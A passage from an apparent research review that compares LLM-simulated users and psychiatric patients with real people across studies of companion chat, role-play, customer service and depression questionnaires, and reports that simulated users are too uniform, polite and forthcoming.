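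| Group | People | Depression | Loneliness | Social anxiety | Exchanges flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 57 | Low | Low | Low | 24.1% |
| Anxiety-dominant | 12 | Low | Moderate | High | 6.0% |
| Mild distress | 10 | Moderate | High | High | 11.2% |
| Comorbid risk | 23 | High | High | High | 8.8% |

Mood rose during the daily sessions in every group, although the rise in the anxiety-dominant group could easily be due to chance. Mentor and supportive-friend characters improved mood in all four groups. Within sessions, mood fell only when people in the comorbid group talked to romantic characters, and that fall was too small to be statistically significant. Over the week, mood declined in the anxiety-dominant group, but the evidence is weak because that group had only 12 people and Deng and colleagues tested several different stretches of days.

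Depression scores fell during the week of use in the two groups that started with moderate or high scores. The chats may have helped, but the study had no comparison group without a chatbot, and people who start with high scores tend to score lower the next time anyway.

Deng and colleagues also report that depression rose again in the mild distress group after people stopped chatting. This is their most worrying finding but one of the least secure. The test statistic for the rise (Z = 1.05) doesn't match the p-value (0.040). If the statistic is right, a change that large would occur by chance about three times in ten. The questionnaire also normally asks about the previous two weeks, so the answers on day 14 would have covered both the week of use and the week without it.

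The healthy group had by far the largest share of flagged exchanges. Across all groups, about 97% of the flags were for violence or harassment, and many users were apparently just enjoying a fight. One participant's mood rating rose from 3 to 4 in a gory exchange with Sukuna, a manga villain. A tester who used the share of flagged exchanges to find vulnerable users would pick the wrong people.

Some of the flags are also doubtful. In one exchange that Deng and colleagues present as harassment, Miles Morales, a version of Spider-Man, complains about fat cats who live off other people's work. Their self-harm example is closer to Joel's case. A participant in the comorbid group asked Walter White, the drug maker in the television series *Breaking Bad*, whether he would rather die or go to prison, and the character chose death. Deng and colleagues worry that the chatbot can't tell role-play from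 a real decision. That is a fair worry, but the question also makes sense as one about the plot. The participant's mood rating was 4 both before and after, which doesn't settle how the question was meant, and the diary didn't include a question about that.

Deng and colleagues found that the first flag for risky content came on average 13% to 46% of the way through a day's chat, and the last came 51% to 93% of the way through. They argue from this that risky content appears after a relationship has built up, but chance would produce much the same pattern. If three flags fell at random points in a conversation, the first would come on average a quarter of the way through and the last three quarters. The flags also varied more from day to day in the vulnerable groups, but some of that variation is expected because those groups were small.

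The main advantage of a diary over a transcript is that it can record changes in mood that the user never mentions to the chatbot. But a diary study can also affect the conversations it measures. Asking for an emoji every five minutes interrupts the story, and people who have agreed to chat for ten minutes a day may behave differently from those who stay up all night talking to a character.

### Teenagers' accounts on Reddit

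Deng and colleagues studied only adults. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) studied teenagers in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*. They searched 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities and extracted 17,053 quotations from 3,930 of those posts. They used a language model to infer whether each poster was 13 to 17 from clues such as mentions of school and parents. In a check of 1,000 posts, about 95% of the model's teenage labels were correct, but it missed about a quarter of the posts by teenagers.

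The quotations describe comfort, exploring an identity and rehearsing relationships, as well as dependence and trouble at school. Some users objected when a chatbot drifted into an unwanted romantic or sexual role. People felt guilt, grief or a sense of obligation toward the chatbot even when they knew it was artificial. A line such as "knows this is only a story" on a simulated user's persona card therefore gives little indication of how much the story can hurt that user.

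The study can't show how common these experiences are, because the search favored posts that combined attachment with distress, or heavy use with attempts to stop. Blake and colleagues note that Character.AI has since stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s, in November 2025, but that teenagers can easily give a false age.

### Role-play missing from the datasets

Transcripts could show how role-play unfolds message by message, but researchers often exclude role-play from their data. Nguyen and colleagues began with 155 donated transcripts from Character.AI and Replika and removed 41 (26%) that consisted only of storytelling, which left 20 of the 130 donors out of the study. *When Chatbots Accommodate* cut 553 donated transcripts to 145, though it removed some because they were too short. It dropped 80% of the Character.AI transcripts and 18% of the Replika transcripts.

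Both teams excluded role-play for essentially the same reason, because someone voicing a character may not be describing their own state. This is sound for what they wanted to measure. If a character swears that she will die without her captain, her author shouldn't be counted as emotionally dependent for that alone. But in Nguyen's study, the lead authors identified the stories by reading the transcripts, and a transcript can't show whether Tam's despair is also Joel's. Joel's conversation would probably have been excluded too.

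The removal also changes what the remaining transcripts represent. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, the remaining Character.AI conversations fell into two groups, coding help and personal disclosure, even though the platform markets itself as entertainment. One of the two Replika groups still mixed venting with role-play, so the filter had not fully separated the two.

Keeping role-play in a dataset without labeling it causes the opposite problem. Blake and colleagues point out that Anthropic's classifiers frequently mistook Dungeons & Dragons games for harmful content. A better approach would be to keep the stories, label them, and study the chatbot's side separately. For example, researchers can check if a chatbot ends a sexual scene when the user asks it to, without knowing whether the user's character speaks for the user. Without these transcripts, testers who simulate role-players have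 little real role-play to compare their simulations with.

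## Experiments comparing simulated users with real ones

To find out whether emotional conversations are the hardest to simulate, researchers need to compare simulated and real users in several kinds of conversation under the same conditions. Simulated users that are unrealistic in emotional conversations may be just as unrealistic when they book flights. Two studies from May 2026 come close to this comparison. PRISM-X found that simulated users differed most from real ones in conversations about emotional wellbeing. The other study, realsim, covers more domains and found its largest mismatches in other kinds of conversation, but it includes few emotional conversations and no companion or role-play sessions.

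### Simulated twins of 530 people

For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbots two years earlier for a dataset called PRISM. Each person talked to four chatbots side by side in four domains: anything at all, something connected with their values, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing. They spent at least two minutes on each set of conversations and then ranked the chatbots.

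GPT-4o then played a simulated twin of each participant, using a persona card with the person's demographic details and two short texts the person had written, one on how an AI should behave and one on their values. The twin received the same instructions as the person, held its own conversations with the same four chatbots, and ranked them too.

Kirk and colleagues measured how much users differed from one another by turning their messages into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. The cosine distance between two embeddings is close to 0 when the texts are alike and grows as they differ. Two requests for tips on work stress, for example, would be closer together than a message about a custody hearing and one about sleeping badly before an exam. The researchers calculated this distance for every pair of users in the same domain, separately for the people and the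 twins.

In all four domains, the twins were much more like one another than the people were. Kirk and colleagues compared the two sets of distances with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap, and it was above 0.90 in every domain. The difference was greatest for emotional wellbeing, where the real conversations varied more than in any other domain and the simulated ones stayed tightly clustered.

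This is the most direct evidence that simulated users are less faithful in emotional conversations than in others, but it is limited. All four results were very poor, with emotional wellbeing the worst. The instructions also invited people to discuss managing stress or to share positive experiences, so most participants were probably not in acute distress. The persona cards may have contributed too, because a person's country and values are a fair guide to which controversies they will bring up, but not to recent events such as falling out with a sister. A card that mentioned the falling-out might have closed some of the gap.

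The twins also wrote differently from people. GPT-5.4 scored the users' side of the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits:

| Trait | Real people | Simulated twins |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness (informality, mistakes, fragments) | 7.28 | 2.27 |
| Relationship-seeking (treating the chatbot as a social peer) | 2.22 | 4.43 |
| Sycophancy toward the chatbot | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Repeating details from the persona card | 1.36 | 3.62 |
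| Disclosing more than the request requires | 2.54 | 3.93 |

These differences appeared in all four domains, so they are general faults of the twins. But they would distort the results most in a test of companion chatbots, because it would start with users who were already looking for a relationship.

The twins' friendliness also didn't depend on how the chatbot behaved. In conversations with at least three user messages, Kirk and colleagues tested whether one side's relationship-seeking predicted the other's in the next turn. When real people talked to chatbots, each extra point in the chatbot's message predicted a rise of 0.074 points in the person's next message, and each extra point in the person's message predicted a rise of 0.139 in the chatbot's. With the twins, the chatbot's effect on the twin was indistinguishable from zero, and the twin's effect on the chatbot was negative (−0.084),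 so chatbots became slightly more reserved after a friendlier message.

The correlations are small and come from short conversations. But attachment to a companion chatbot presumably grows through exchanges of this kind, as delusions seem to in Mehta and colleagues' model. A twin that starts out friendly and stays that way can't show whether a chatbot would draw a reserved person into a relationship.

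In the rankings, however, the twins picked the participant's favorite chatbot in 32.3% of trials, compared with 25% by chance, and they did better on emotional wellbeing and values than in unguided chat. Averaged over everyone, they put the four chatbots in the same order as the people did. A developer who only wanted to know which of the four people liked best could therefore have used the twins, provided that the order of the chatbots was random. Random order matters because the twins ranked the first chatbot best in 44.9% of trials and the last one best in only 7.2%. The twins would have been much less useful for learning how a chatbot responds to the whole range of people who talk to it about their feelings.

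*CUEing User Simulators* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that personal conversations are always harder to simulate. One of its measures is how well a simulated conversation can be matched to the person it imitates. Scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.51 on conversations from the original PRISM dataset, but only from 0.01 to 0.15 on collaborative tasks. People probably reveal less of themselves while working on a task, which leaves less for a simulated user to imitate.

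### A thousand task conversations

PRISM-X participants talked about their wellbeing because researchers asked them to. For realsim, Liu and colleagues instead used 1,000 conversations that people had started for their own reasons, taken from the public collections WildChat and LMSYS-1M. The conversations cover 16 domains, including cybersecurity, job applications, song and poem writing, general health and mental health.

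Seven simulated users attempted the same tasks. One was UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages. The other six were made by giving GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3 each a generic persona and then a fitted one. Liu and colleagues compared the simulated conversations with the real ones on eight dimensions: what users wanted, what feedback they gave, which emotions they expressed, what personal details they disclosed, what they seemed to know, how much they wrote, how complex their language was, and how many mistakes they made.

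Where a dimension sorts messages into categories, the comparison uses total variation distance. If p is the real share of a category and q is the simulated share, the distance is half the sum of |p − q| over all categories. Suppose 100 messages from real widows include 60 neutral, 30 sad and 10 angry ones, while 100 from simulated widows include 30 neutral, 60 sad and 10 joyful ones. The differences are 30, 30, 10 and 10 percentage points, and half their sum is 40, so the distance is 40%. This means 40 of the simulated messages would have to change category for the two sets to match. The distance doesn't depend on when each emotion appears, so it could be 0 even if the simulated widows were sad when discussing food and neutral when discussing their husbands.

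The table gives the distances for three of the dimensions and the average number of words the user wrote per conversation, which was 150 for real users. A user can disclose several kinds of personal detail in one conversation, so the distances for personal details may not be on quite the same scale as the others.

| Simulated user | Feedback | Emotion | Personal details | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
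| UserLM | 6.7 | 3.0 | 22.7 | 90 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic | 45.4 | 18.8 | 49.6 | 418 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fitted persona | 45.3 | 18.7 | 77.7 | 524 |
| GPT-5.2, generic | 27.5 | 5.2 | 58.0 | 659 |
| GPT-5.2, fitted persona | 27.3 | 2.1 | 91.5 | 2,102 |
| Gemma 3, generic | 27.6 | 11.9 | 57.9 | 309 |
| Gemma 3, fitted persona | 25.4 | 10.3 | 89.0 | 412 |

The feedback distances are large mainly because simulated users praised the chatbot much more than real ones did. UserLM came closest to real users on feedback and personal details, which is partly expected because its training data also came from WildChat.

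The fitted personas made disclosure less realistic with all three models, so writing a fuller persona card may not improve a simulated user. The model seems to treat the card as a list of things to mention, and adding to Marian's biography might only make the model recite more details. PRISM-X also found that simulated users repeated their profiles.

Most of the simulated users came closest to real ones on emotion. GPT-5.2 with a fitted persona was only 2.1 points away. The test was probably easy, though, so this result may not show that emotion is easy to simulate. An automatic classifier labelled each sentence as neutral or as one of six emotions, defaulting to neutral when it was less than 75% confident. People who want help with a spreadsheet probably write mostly neutral sentences, so a simulated user can score well by showing little emotion.

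UserLM matched real users less well when Liu and colleagues compared how emotion varied between domains. Real users expressed more sadness when writing songs and poems than when thinking up brand names, and UserLM didn't reproduce this difference. Even the pattern in real users is hard to interpret, because the classifier can't distinguish a user's own sadness from sadness in the song or poem they are writing.

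Mental health did not stand out as the hardest domain to simulate. The knowledge simulated users appeared to have differed most from real users' knowledge in general health and in discussions of law, history and politics, and least in brand names and job applications. In one general health conversation, the real user gave a patient's blood pressure, temperature and lung sounds and wanted a diagnosis. UserLM, given a short summary of the task, generated a made-up case of a 13-year-old boy having a panic attack. GPT-4o-mini's simulated users matched real users' goals least well in job applications, where real people told the chatbot to write the résumé and simulated ones asked how to improve it.

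These results weaken the claim that emotional conversations are always the hardest, but they can't refute it. Only 62 of the dialogues concern mental health, and a percentage estimated from 62 cases can easily be off by 12 points. Liu and colleagues also selected dialogues in a way that removed much of what makes such conversations difficult. They kept only conversations with at least four turns on a single task, and sometimes cut everything after the subject changed. Marian's conversation, which moves from soup to her husband after one exchange, would not have qualified.

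They also used only the non-toxic part of WildChat. That filter probably removed sexual role-play and some talk of self-harm. Judging by the flags in Deng and colleagues' diary study, it probably also removed a lot of harmless fiction.

### Customers and shoppers

Part of the problem has nothing to do with emotion, since simulated users also differ from people in ordinary tasks. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the airline and retail customers in τ-Bench and compared them with 31 simulated users. Both groups did the same 165 tasks with the same customer-service chatbot. The people were also acting, and they had the same task instructions as the models, so the differences can't be explained by missing information, which may explain some of the PRISM-X results.

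When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of human customers' messages. Only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. Simulated customers tended to give their order numbers and other details all at once. When something went wrong, they politely tried another approach, where a person might write "This is ridiculous". The chatbot completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones.

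Zhou and colleagues also calculated similarity scores from 0 to 100. On communication style, the best simulated user scored 60.8, while separate groups of people scored 87.4 when compared with each other. On reactions to errors, which include emotional and accusing language, the best simulated user scored 88.1 and people scored 93.5. Frustration was therefore not the worst mismatch, at least for the best model. But the reaction score comes from counting words and phrases in all of a user's messages, even those where nothing had gone wrong, so a simulated customer could score well while getting annoyed at the wrong moment.

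When Zhou and colleagues rewrote GPT-5-mini's instructions to account for these faults, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They warn that their findings may not extend to clinical or open-ended social conversations.

*ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) tested frustration more directly, collecting 4,146 conversations between 897 people and a clothes-shopping assistant. In about a fifth of the tasks, the assistant was designed to be unhelpful and confusing. Afterwards, participants reviewed each conversation and reported how they had felt at every turn. Frustration averaged 0.16 with the bad assistant and 0.06 with the good one.

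Meshi and Goldman (2026) explain in a shorter article of the same name that a simulated shopper given only written instructions stayed polite and patient with the bad assistant. Two others learned from real conversations, one through examples in its prompt and the other through training. Both became more frustrated with the bad assistant, even though their examples all came from conversations with the good one. So language models can imitate at least mild irritation when they have suitable data. It is unknown whether the same would work for despair, and suitable data would be much harder to collect.

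The participants' own reports also show how little emotion is visible in a transcript. Other people who read the conversations were poor at judging how frustrated the shopper had been. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.12 with the shopper's own, where 1 is perfect agreement, and a language model did about as well, at 0.168. The readers and the model agreed with each other much more, at 0.485. Comparisons of emotions in real and simulated transcripts, as in realsim, therefore cover what an outsider would notice, and someone who hides suicidal thoughts from a chatbot could look the same as someone who has none.

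People are also poor at recognizing simulated users. In *PersonaForge* (2026), readers tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones in 64 transcripts of practical tasks and were right 51.6% of the time, about as often as chance. But a classifier that Meshi and colleagues trained on shopping conversations was 99% accurate, and one that used only counts of words and word pairs was 92% accurate. For testing, it matters more whether the target model responds differently to simulated users. In PRISM-X, chatbots were more sycophantic toward simulated twins than toward people (by 0.41 points out of 10) and much more opinionated (by 1.25 points).

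Newer simulated users have narrowed the gap on practical tasks. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, counted a conversation as valid if it conveyed at least 80% of what the user wanted, ended properly, passed basic quality checks and was classified as human by at least one of three automatic detectors. Their model, UserLM-2.0, produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator and 80.2% for real conversations. On tasks with a single goal, UserLM-2.0 did as well as real users (91% compared with 88%), but with seven goals its rate fell to 13%.

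General assistants still had trouble sounding human. At least one detector classified GPT-5.6 Sol as human in only 10.2% of conversations. The model used about 83 words for each piece of information it conveyed, compared with 59 for UserLM-2.0 and 34 for real people. Two other assistants revealed 70% to 77% of the task in their first message, while people revealed 56%.

This standard of validity doesn't suit a companion session. Marian has no list of requirements to convey, and the task of keeping her company has no end point. Gul and colleagues also trained and tested their model only on the non-toxic part of WildChat. Their results show that simulated users can become much more realistic when researchers have plenty of real conversations and a clear idea of what each user wants, but researchers usually have neither for companion and role-play sessions.

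### Simulated users that correct themselves

The simulated users in these studies are mostly too agreeable, though those based on some newer models are not. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took WildChat conversations in which the chatbot had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed, and compared the user's real next message with what a simulated user wrote at the same point. A language model labeled whether the user pushed back in each message.

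Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. GPT-6 Luna, simulating users, did so after 27.1% of each. Claude Sonnet 5.5 pushed back more often than real users, after 50.0% of challenges and 33.0% of endorsements, but like them it did so more often when challenged. Claude Haiku 4.5 pushed back less often than real users, at 13.5% and 7.1% respectively. A tester therefore can't assume that a simulated user is too compliant, or apply the same correction to every model.

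When GPT-6 Luna simulated the user, its pushback depended mainly on whether the chatbot was right. It pushed back 58.1% of the time when the chatbot endorsed a position that a language model judged incorrect, compared with 12.2% for real users. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the chatbot agreed with part of the argument. The real user then repeated the claim, while the simulated user explained why its own argument was wrong.

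This could seriously distort a test for delusional spirals, in which the chatbot endorses a false belief and the user becomes more certain of it. If the simulated user objects instead, the spiral never starts and the chatbot looks safer than it is. Huang's conversations were not about delusions, and a persona card that tells the simulated user to insist on a belief might prevent the problem. GPT-6 Luna pushed back less often after incorrect endorsements when it was instructed to use only what the user had shown and to react to whether the chatbot agreed. The rate fell from 56.6% to 41.3%, which is still far above the human rate.

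### Distress

*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated conversations in which users seek mental health support with transcripts of real counseling sessions. The study used 240 profiles from a US health survey, a third of them from people in serious distress. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played these people in conversations with a chatbot. Its instructions, which a psychotherapist had reviewed, were to write briefly and casually, treat personal information as private and avoid telling the person's whole story.

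The simulated users revealed about as many kinds of personal information as the real counseling clients, but the kinds differed. A language model looked for 21 kinds and found an average of 9.03 in the simulated conversations and 9.11 in the real ones. The simulated users revealed how depressed they were in 86% of conversations, compared with 27% for the clients. The clients were much more likely to reveal their age (88% against 47%) and sex (86% against 25%), often through passing remarks about work or family.

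Part of this difference may come from the setting. A counselor may ask a new client's age, for example. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes a safety test for mental health chatbots, cautions against judging realism by comparison with talk therapy because people are usually much more direct with chatbots. Real chatbot users might therefore mention depression more often than these clients did.

Even so, the simulated users' distress was unusually easy to detect. After a conversation with about 12 user messages, the language model's first guess at which of three distress levels the user had was right 65% of the time. Sehgal and colleagues' best classifier had real people's entire ChatGPT histories but could barely distinguish people with depression symptoms from people without them. The results aren't directly comparable because the tasks and measures differ, but they suggest that simulated distress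 is much more obvious than real distress, which would make a chatbot's job easier.

The evidence supports a limited version of the claim that distress is hard to simulate. Simulated users are too wordy, too forthcoming and too similar to one another in every kind of conversation that researchers have compared. In conversations about emotional wellbeing, PRISM-X found them even more alike, and Wang and colleagues found that they put their symptoms first. The general faults also matter more in these conversations. A simulated customer who gives an order number too early saves the chatbot one question, but a simulated suicidal user who explains everything at once removes the hardest part of the test. None of these studies compares real and simulated users talking to a chatbot during an acute crisis, so they don't show how large the gap is when mistakes are most dangerous.

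### Companionship and fiction

*CompanionSim* (2026), a study of how people perceive humanlike chatbots, comes closest to a direct comparison for companionship. Participants rated the chatbots in simulated companion conversations as more natural than those in real conversation logs, but the difference was significant only for the 39 real conversations from Replika's Reddit forum.

This result doesn't show that simulated companion users are realistic, because the ratings were of the chatbot, not the user. People also tend to post Replika conversations because something odd happened in them, which may well make those conversations seem unnatural. If readers find real companion chats less natural than invented ones, a high naturalness rating doesn't show that the invented ones resemble real chats. A simulated user could be rated lower for behaving like the person who angrily told Replika to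 pretend to be human for once.

The relationship-seeking results in PRISM-X are more informative about companion users, although its participants were paid to talk to unfamiliar chatbots for a few minutes. These results suggest that simulated users are too friendly at the start and don't adjust to how friendly the chatbot is. Neither study followed users over weeks, so neither can show whether simulated users would become attached, lose interest or come back after a month as real ones might.

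Researchers have begun to compare simulated and real role-players one message at a time. For *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026), five volunteers wrote 5,133 messages to role-play chatbots and rated their satisfaction as they went. The researchers replayed these sessions and had a simulated user write its own version of each message. A judge then chose between the two versions. According to the paper, when a general language model plays the user, its messages often read like conspicuously polished narration. A real user might type five words and leave the chatbot to describe a storm, while a simulated user would write the description itself. That would change the test, because the chatbot would have less of the story to invent and fewer chances to take it somewhere harmful.

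Five people can't represent everyone who writes stories with chatbots. Comparing single messages also leaves out the editing that role-players do. A simulated Joel could write every message convincingly and still be a poor substitute if he accepted a scene the real Joel would have erased.

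## Simulated patients compared with real patients

Researchers have few real companion or role-play sessions to compare with simulated ones. They have far more data on depression and anxiety, because many thousands of people have filled in standard symptom questionnaires. A language model playing a patient can fill in the same questionnaires. *The Average Patient* (2026) compares real people's answers with those of simulated psychiatric patients, which counselors practice on and developers use to test AI therapists.

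Researchers usually evaluate simulated patients by asking clinicians whether a transcript is plausible, or by comparing the patients' total scores with those of the population. Neither check would reveal that a hundred simulated patients are nearly the same person, since each transcript could be plausible and the total scores could still be distributed as they are in the population.

### Different symptoms behind the same score

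The main questionnaire in the study is the PHQ-9, a standard measure of depression. It lists nine symptoms, including loss of interest, poor sleep, and thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead. People rate how often each one has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), and the ratings add up to a score out of 27. A score of 5 to 9 is mild depression, 10 to 14 moderate, 15 to 19 moderately severe, and 20 or more severe.

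People with very different symptoms can get the same total score. On nine items, one person can score 18 by answering 2 to every item, and another by answering 3 to six items and 0 to three. Their answers differ by one point on six items and two points on the other three, or 12 points in total. Two people who both answer 3 to six items and 0 to three would differ by 18 points if they had no zeros on the same items.

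The study's diversity measure is the average of this difference over random pairs of people with the same total. Let r(a) be the share of people at that total who choose answer a to an item. The item adds the sum of |a − b| × r(a) × r(b) over all combinations of answers a and b. For example, an item adds 1.5 points if half the people answer 0 and half answer 3, and nothing if everyone gives the same answer. The study compares simulated patients only with real people who have the same total, so a model isn't marked down just for playing sicker patients.

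The formula doesn't measure which symptoms occur together. A simulator could match the diversity of real patients by changing answers at random, but its patients would still be unrealistic because random changes don't reproduce links between symptoms, such as the one between poor sleep and tiredness. *The Average Patient* also measures how symptoms are correlated at a fixed total. On this measure, 16 of the 17 models tested resembled the population less than real samples did. Adding random noise until the models' answers were as varied as real people's made the resemblance worse.

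### How much a persona card can contribute

Differences among simulated patients can come from their persona cards or from chance in how the model answers a given card. *The Average Patient* expresses this as an inequality called the information budget:

H(answers) ≤ I(card; answers) + the sum over items of H(answer | card)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit. I is how much information the answers contain about the card, which can't exceed the information in the card itself. A card that names one of four severities carries at most two bits. A card that gives one of 400 different client descriptions carries up to 8.6 bits, enough for every client to answer differently.

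When the card holds only two bits of information, nearly all the variety in answers has to come from chance, and the models' answers showed little random variation. The entropy of their answers to a PHQ-9 item averaged between 0.29 and 0.73 bits, out of a maximum of 2, compared with 1.15 to 1.51 bits for real people with the same totals. Over nine items, the least varied model's 0.29 bits per item add up to about 2.6 bits, the equivalent of six equally likely answer sheets. The most varied model reached the equivalent of 97, and real people about 1,300 to 12,500. These are rough estimates from 50 forms per severity, but the gap is far too large to be a sampling error.

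The study's explanation, the "average-patient hypothesis", is that a model given only a condition and a severity will usually give the answer typical of that condition and severity on each item. If a model gave the typical answer 95% of the time on every PHQ-9 item, at least 55% of its forms for a given card would be identical, and two forms would differ by at most 2.7 points on average. Since all nine items are core symptoms of depression, the typical answer is never "not at all", so the simulated patient would have every symptom. A mild patient would answer 1 on every item, a moderate patient 2 and a severe patient 3, for totals of 9, 18 and 27. The moderate patient's total would be above the moderate range, which ends at 14.

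### Flat profiles

The 17 models included GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but none of the strongest models of late 2026. Each model received a one-line description, such as "You are a person living with moderately severe depression", and filled in each questionnaire 50 times per severity. It also filled in each one another 50 times per severity with an added warning that such questionnaires contain checks for exaggeration. The warning barely helped, removing less than half a symptom on average from every model's PHQ-9 answers.

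The hypothesis predicted total scores fairly well. Models told that they were mildly, moderately or severely depressed had median scores of 12, 17 and 25. The mild patients scored higher than predicted, perhaps because the models read "mild depression" as a diagnosis, which usually requires a score of at least 10. But two models also scored above the mild range on at least 94% of forms when the card described only a mild effect on daily life. On single items, the most likely answer matched the prediction 63% to 85% of the time.

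Real people who scored 15 to 24 on the PHQ-9 answered "not at all" to 10% to 15% of items, while patients simulated by the models with scores in that range did so for 0% to 4.5%. Nearly every simulated patient had all of the first eight symptoms, compared with 47% to 60% of real people with the same totals. The table extends the comparison to other questionnaires. The ranges cover the 17 models, and the second column shows how many times more varied real people were.

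| Questionnaire and real sample | Real variation ÷ simulated | Real people with every symptom | Simulated patients with every symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9), 41,714 US adults | 3.5–11.2 | 25% | 40–86% |
| Depression (PHQ-9), 2,359 older patients in rural China | 3.2–8.2 | 22% | 31–89% |
| Anxiety (GAD-7), 31,132 US adults | 3.9–10.7 | 45% | 71–100% |
| General distress (K6), 82,339 US adults | 2.5–10.0 | 63% | 83–100% |
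| Physical symptoms (PHQ-15), 2,025 UK adults | 2.1–5.4 | 41% | 2–58% |
| Obsessive-compulsive symptoms (OCI-R), 1,406 UK adults | 2.0–4.2 | 51% | 5–98% |
| Post-traumatic stress (ITQ), 2,025 UK adults | 1.5–4.3 | 74% | 81–100% |
| Eating disorders (EDE-Q), 2,090 Mexican adults | 2.7–5.5 | 18% | 71–100% |

Most of these samples come from the general population, but the Chinese sample consisted of people entering a trial of depression care. They were even less likely to have all nine symptoms than Americans with the same scores (2.5% against 5.0%), which is evidence against real patients having flatter symptom profiles than the table suggests.

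On the physical and obsessive-compulsive questionnaires, the models gave their patients all the typical symptoms and left out the less expected ones, so they weren't simply agreeing to everything. Only 21% of simulated patients reported fainting spells, compared with 76% of real people with the same total scores, presumably because fainting isn't a symptom one expects of someone with many physical complaints.

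The same tendency distorts the link between suicidal thoughts and other symptoms. Among real people who scored 15 to 24 on the PHQ-9, 43% reported thoughts of death or self-harm, compared with 60% to 100% of simulated patients, depending on the model. The researchers also trained a statistical model on simulated answers to predict these thoughts from the other eight symptoms. It predicted almost no risk for people who scored below 10 on those symptoms. For those who scored 15 or more, it predicted a risk of 73% to 99%, but the actual rate was 38.5% to 57.5%. A test suite built from such patients would include hardly anyone who has suicidal thoughts but few other symptoms, and these are probably the people a chatbot is most likely to overlook.

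### People who faked an injury

Perhaps nobody can imitate a patient well without being one. *The Average Patient* tests this with data that two psychologists, Boskovic and Giromini, collected from university students. Sixty-nine had been injured, mostly psychologically. Another 39 had not, but were asked to pretend that they had in order to get a tuition discount. A third group of 46 uninjured students answered honestly. All three groups rated 20 post-traumatic symptoms, and the 17 models then played the same roles.

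The students who faked answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same totals, and the difference could be due to chance. Models playing injured students did so at most 0.37 times as often. A classifier couldn't tell the fakers from the injured students, but it could identify 16 of the 17 models. When the models were asked to fake, 15 of them also raised their total scores and gave more extreme answers, which the human fakers didn't do.

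Untrained people lying for money resembled real patients more closely than any of the models did. But this evidence comes from one small study, and the models' scores were often so high that they could be compared with only 14 to 24 of the injured students, so the classifier result is weak. The difference in "not at all" answers is more reliable, and it remained when the researchers looked only at the score range that included most of the fakers.

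### Remedies

*The Average Patient* tests whether a better persona card solves the problem by trying several on seven of the models. The table shows the median results for the PHQ-9, with variation given as a percentage of the variation among real people with the same total scores.

| What the model received | Variation | "Not at all" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Severity only | 16% | 0.0% |
| Severity and a reminder that people differ | 29% | 0.1% |
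| Severity and a short biography | 23% | 0.0% |
| A target score instead of a severity | 35% | 0.2% |
| A target score and five real people's answers | 48% | 0.5% |
| Published patient descriptions (TalkDep) | 41% | 0.0% |
| Published client intake forms (CACTUS) | 39% | 1.1% |
| Real people | 100% | 9.9% |

The models almost never answered "not at all", even when the prompt included a reminder that most people have some of the problems "not at all" and ended with "Answer as one specific person, not as an average". The 400 CACTUS intake forms, which describe each client's problem, history and relationships, contained enough information for every client to answer differently. But across all 17 models, only 43% to 68% of the answer sheets were distinct, compared with 97% to 98% for real people. Liu and colleagues found that simulated users recite the details when given a fuller card, but here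 the extra details hardly affected which symptoms the simulated patients reported.

Larger models did not reliably produce more varied simulated patients. Letting models reason before answering brought most of the total scores into the right severity range, but the simulated patients still reported almost every symptom. None of the 52 combinations of model and settings produced more than 57% of the variation seen among real patients.

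The best remedy was to give each simulated patient a real person's PHQ-9 answers as private background, instead of asking the model to invent the symptoms. The researchers also told the model never to recite the answers as a list. An interviewer then asked one question about each symptom, and another language model filled in the PHQ-9 from the transcript. Interviews based on real answers had a diversity of 3.30 to 4.91 points, compared with 0.36 to 1.01 for interviews based only on a severity level. That restored half to two thirds of the variation in the real answers. Profiles generated by a statistical model of the population worked about as well, and they are useful where real answers are too private to share. However, they don't reproduce the way symptoms cluster.

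Real answers also made the interviews a better test. With patients who had real profiles, the interviewing system correctly identified whether a symptom was present 96% to 98% of the time. Those patients lacked 18.8% of the first eight symptoms, so a system that reported every symptom as present would have been right 81% of the time. Patients given only a severity level lacked almost no symptoms, so reporting every symptom as present would have worked just as well as the interviewing system.

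The remedy doesn't stop the simulated patients from exaggerating their symptoms. Five graduate students without clinical training read 64 of the transcripts. When the real person had reported a symptom on "several days", the students rated it as more frequent 75% of the time. The model given the same task did so 91% of the time. Since human readers made the same mistake, part of the exaggeration must come from how the simulated patients talk.

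Testers also need to check whether software between the two models is altering the conversation. A content filter on the cloud platform removed 79% of the answers that Llama 3.3's severity-only patients gave to interviewers' questions about suicidal thoughts. In a direct test, the filter even blocked a patient's statement that they had never had such thoughts.

### Too agreeable, or stuck on no

Questionnaires show which symptoms a simulated patient has but not how it behaves in conversation. Evidence about its behavior comes mainly from counselors and trainees who have talked with simulated patients.

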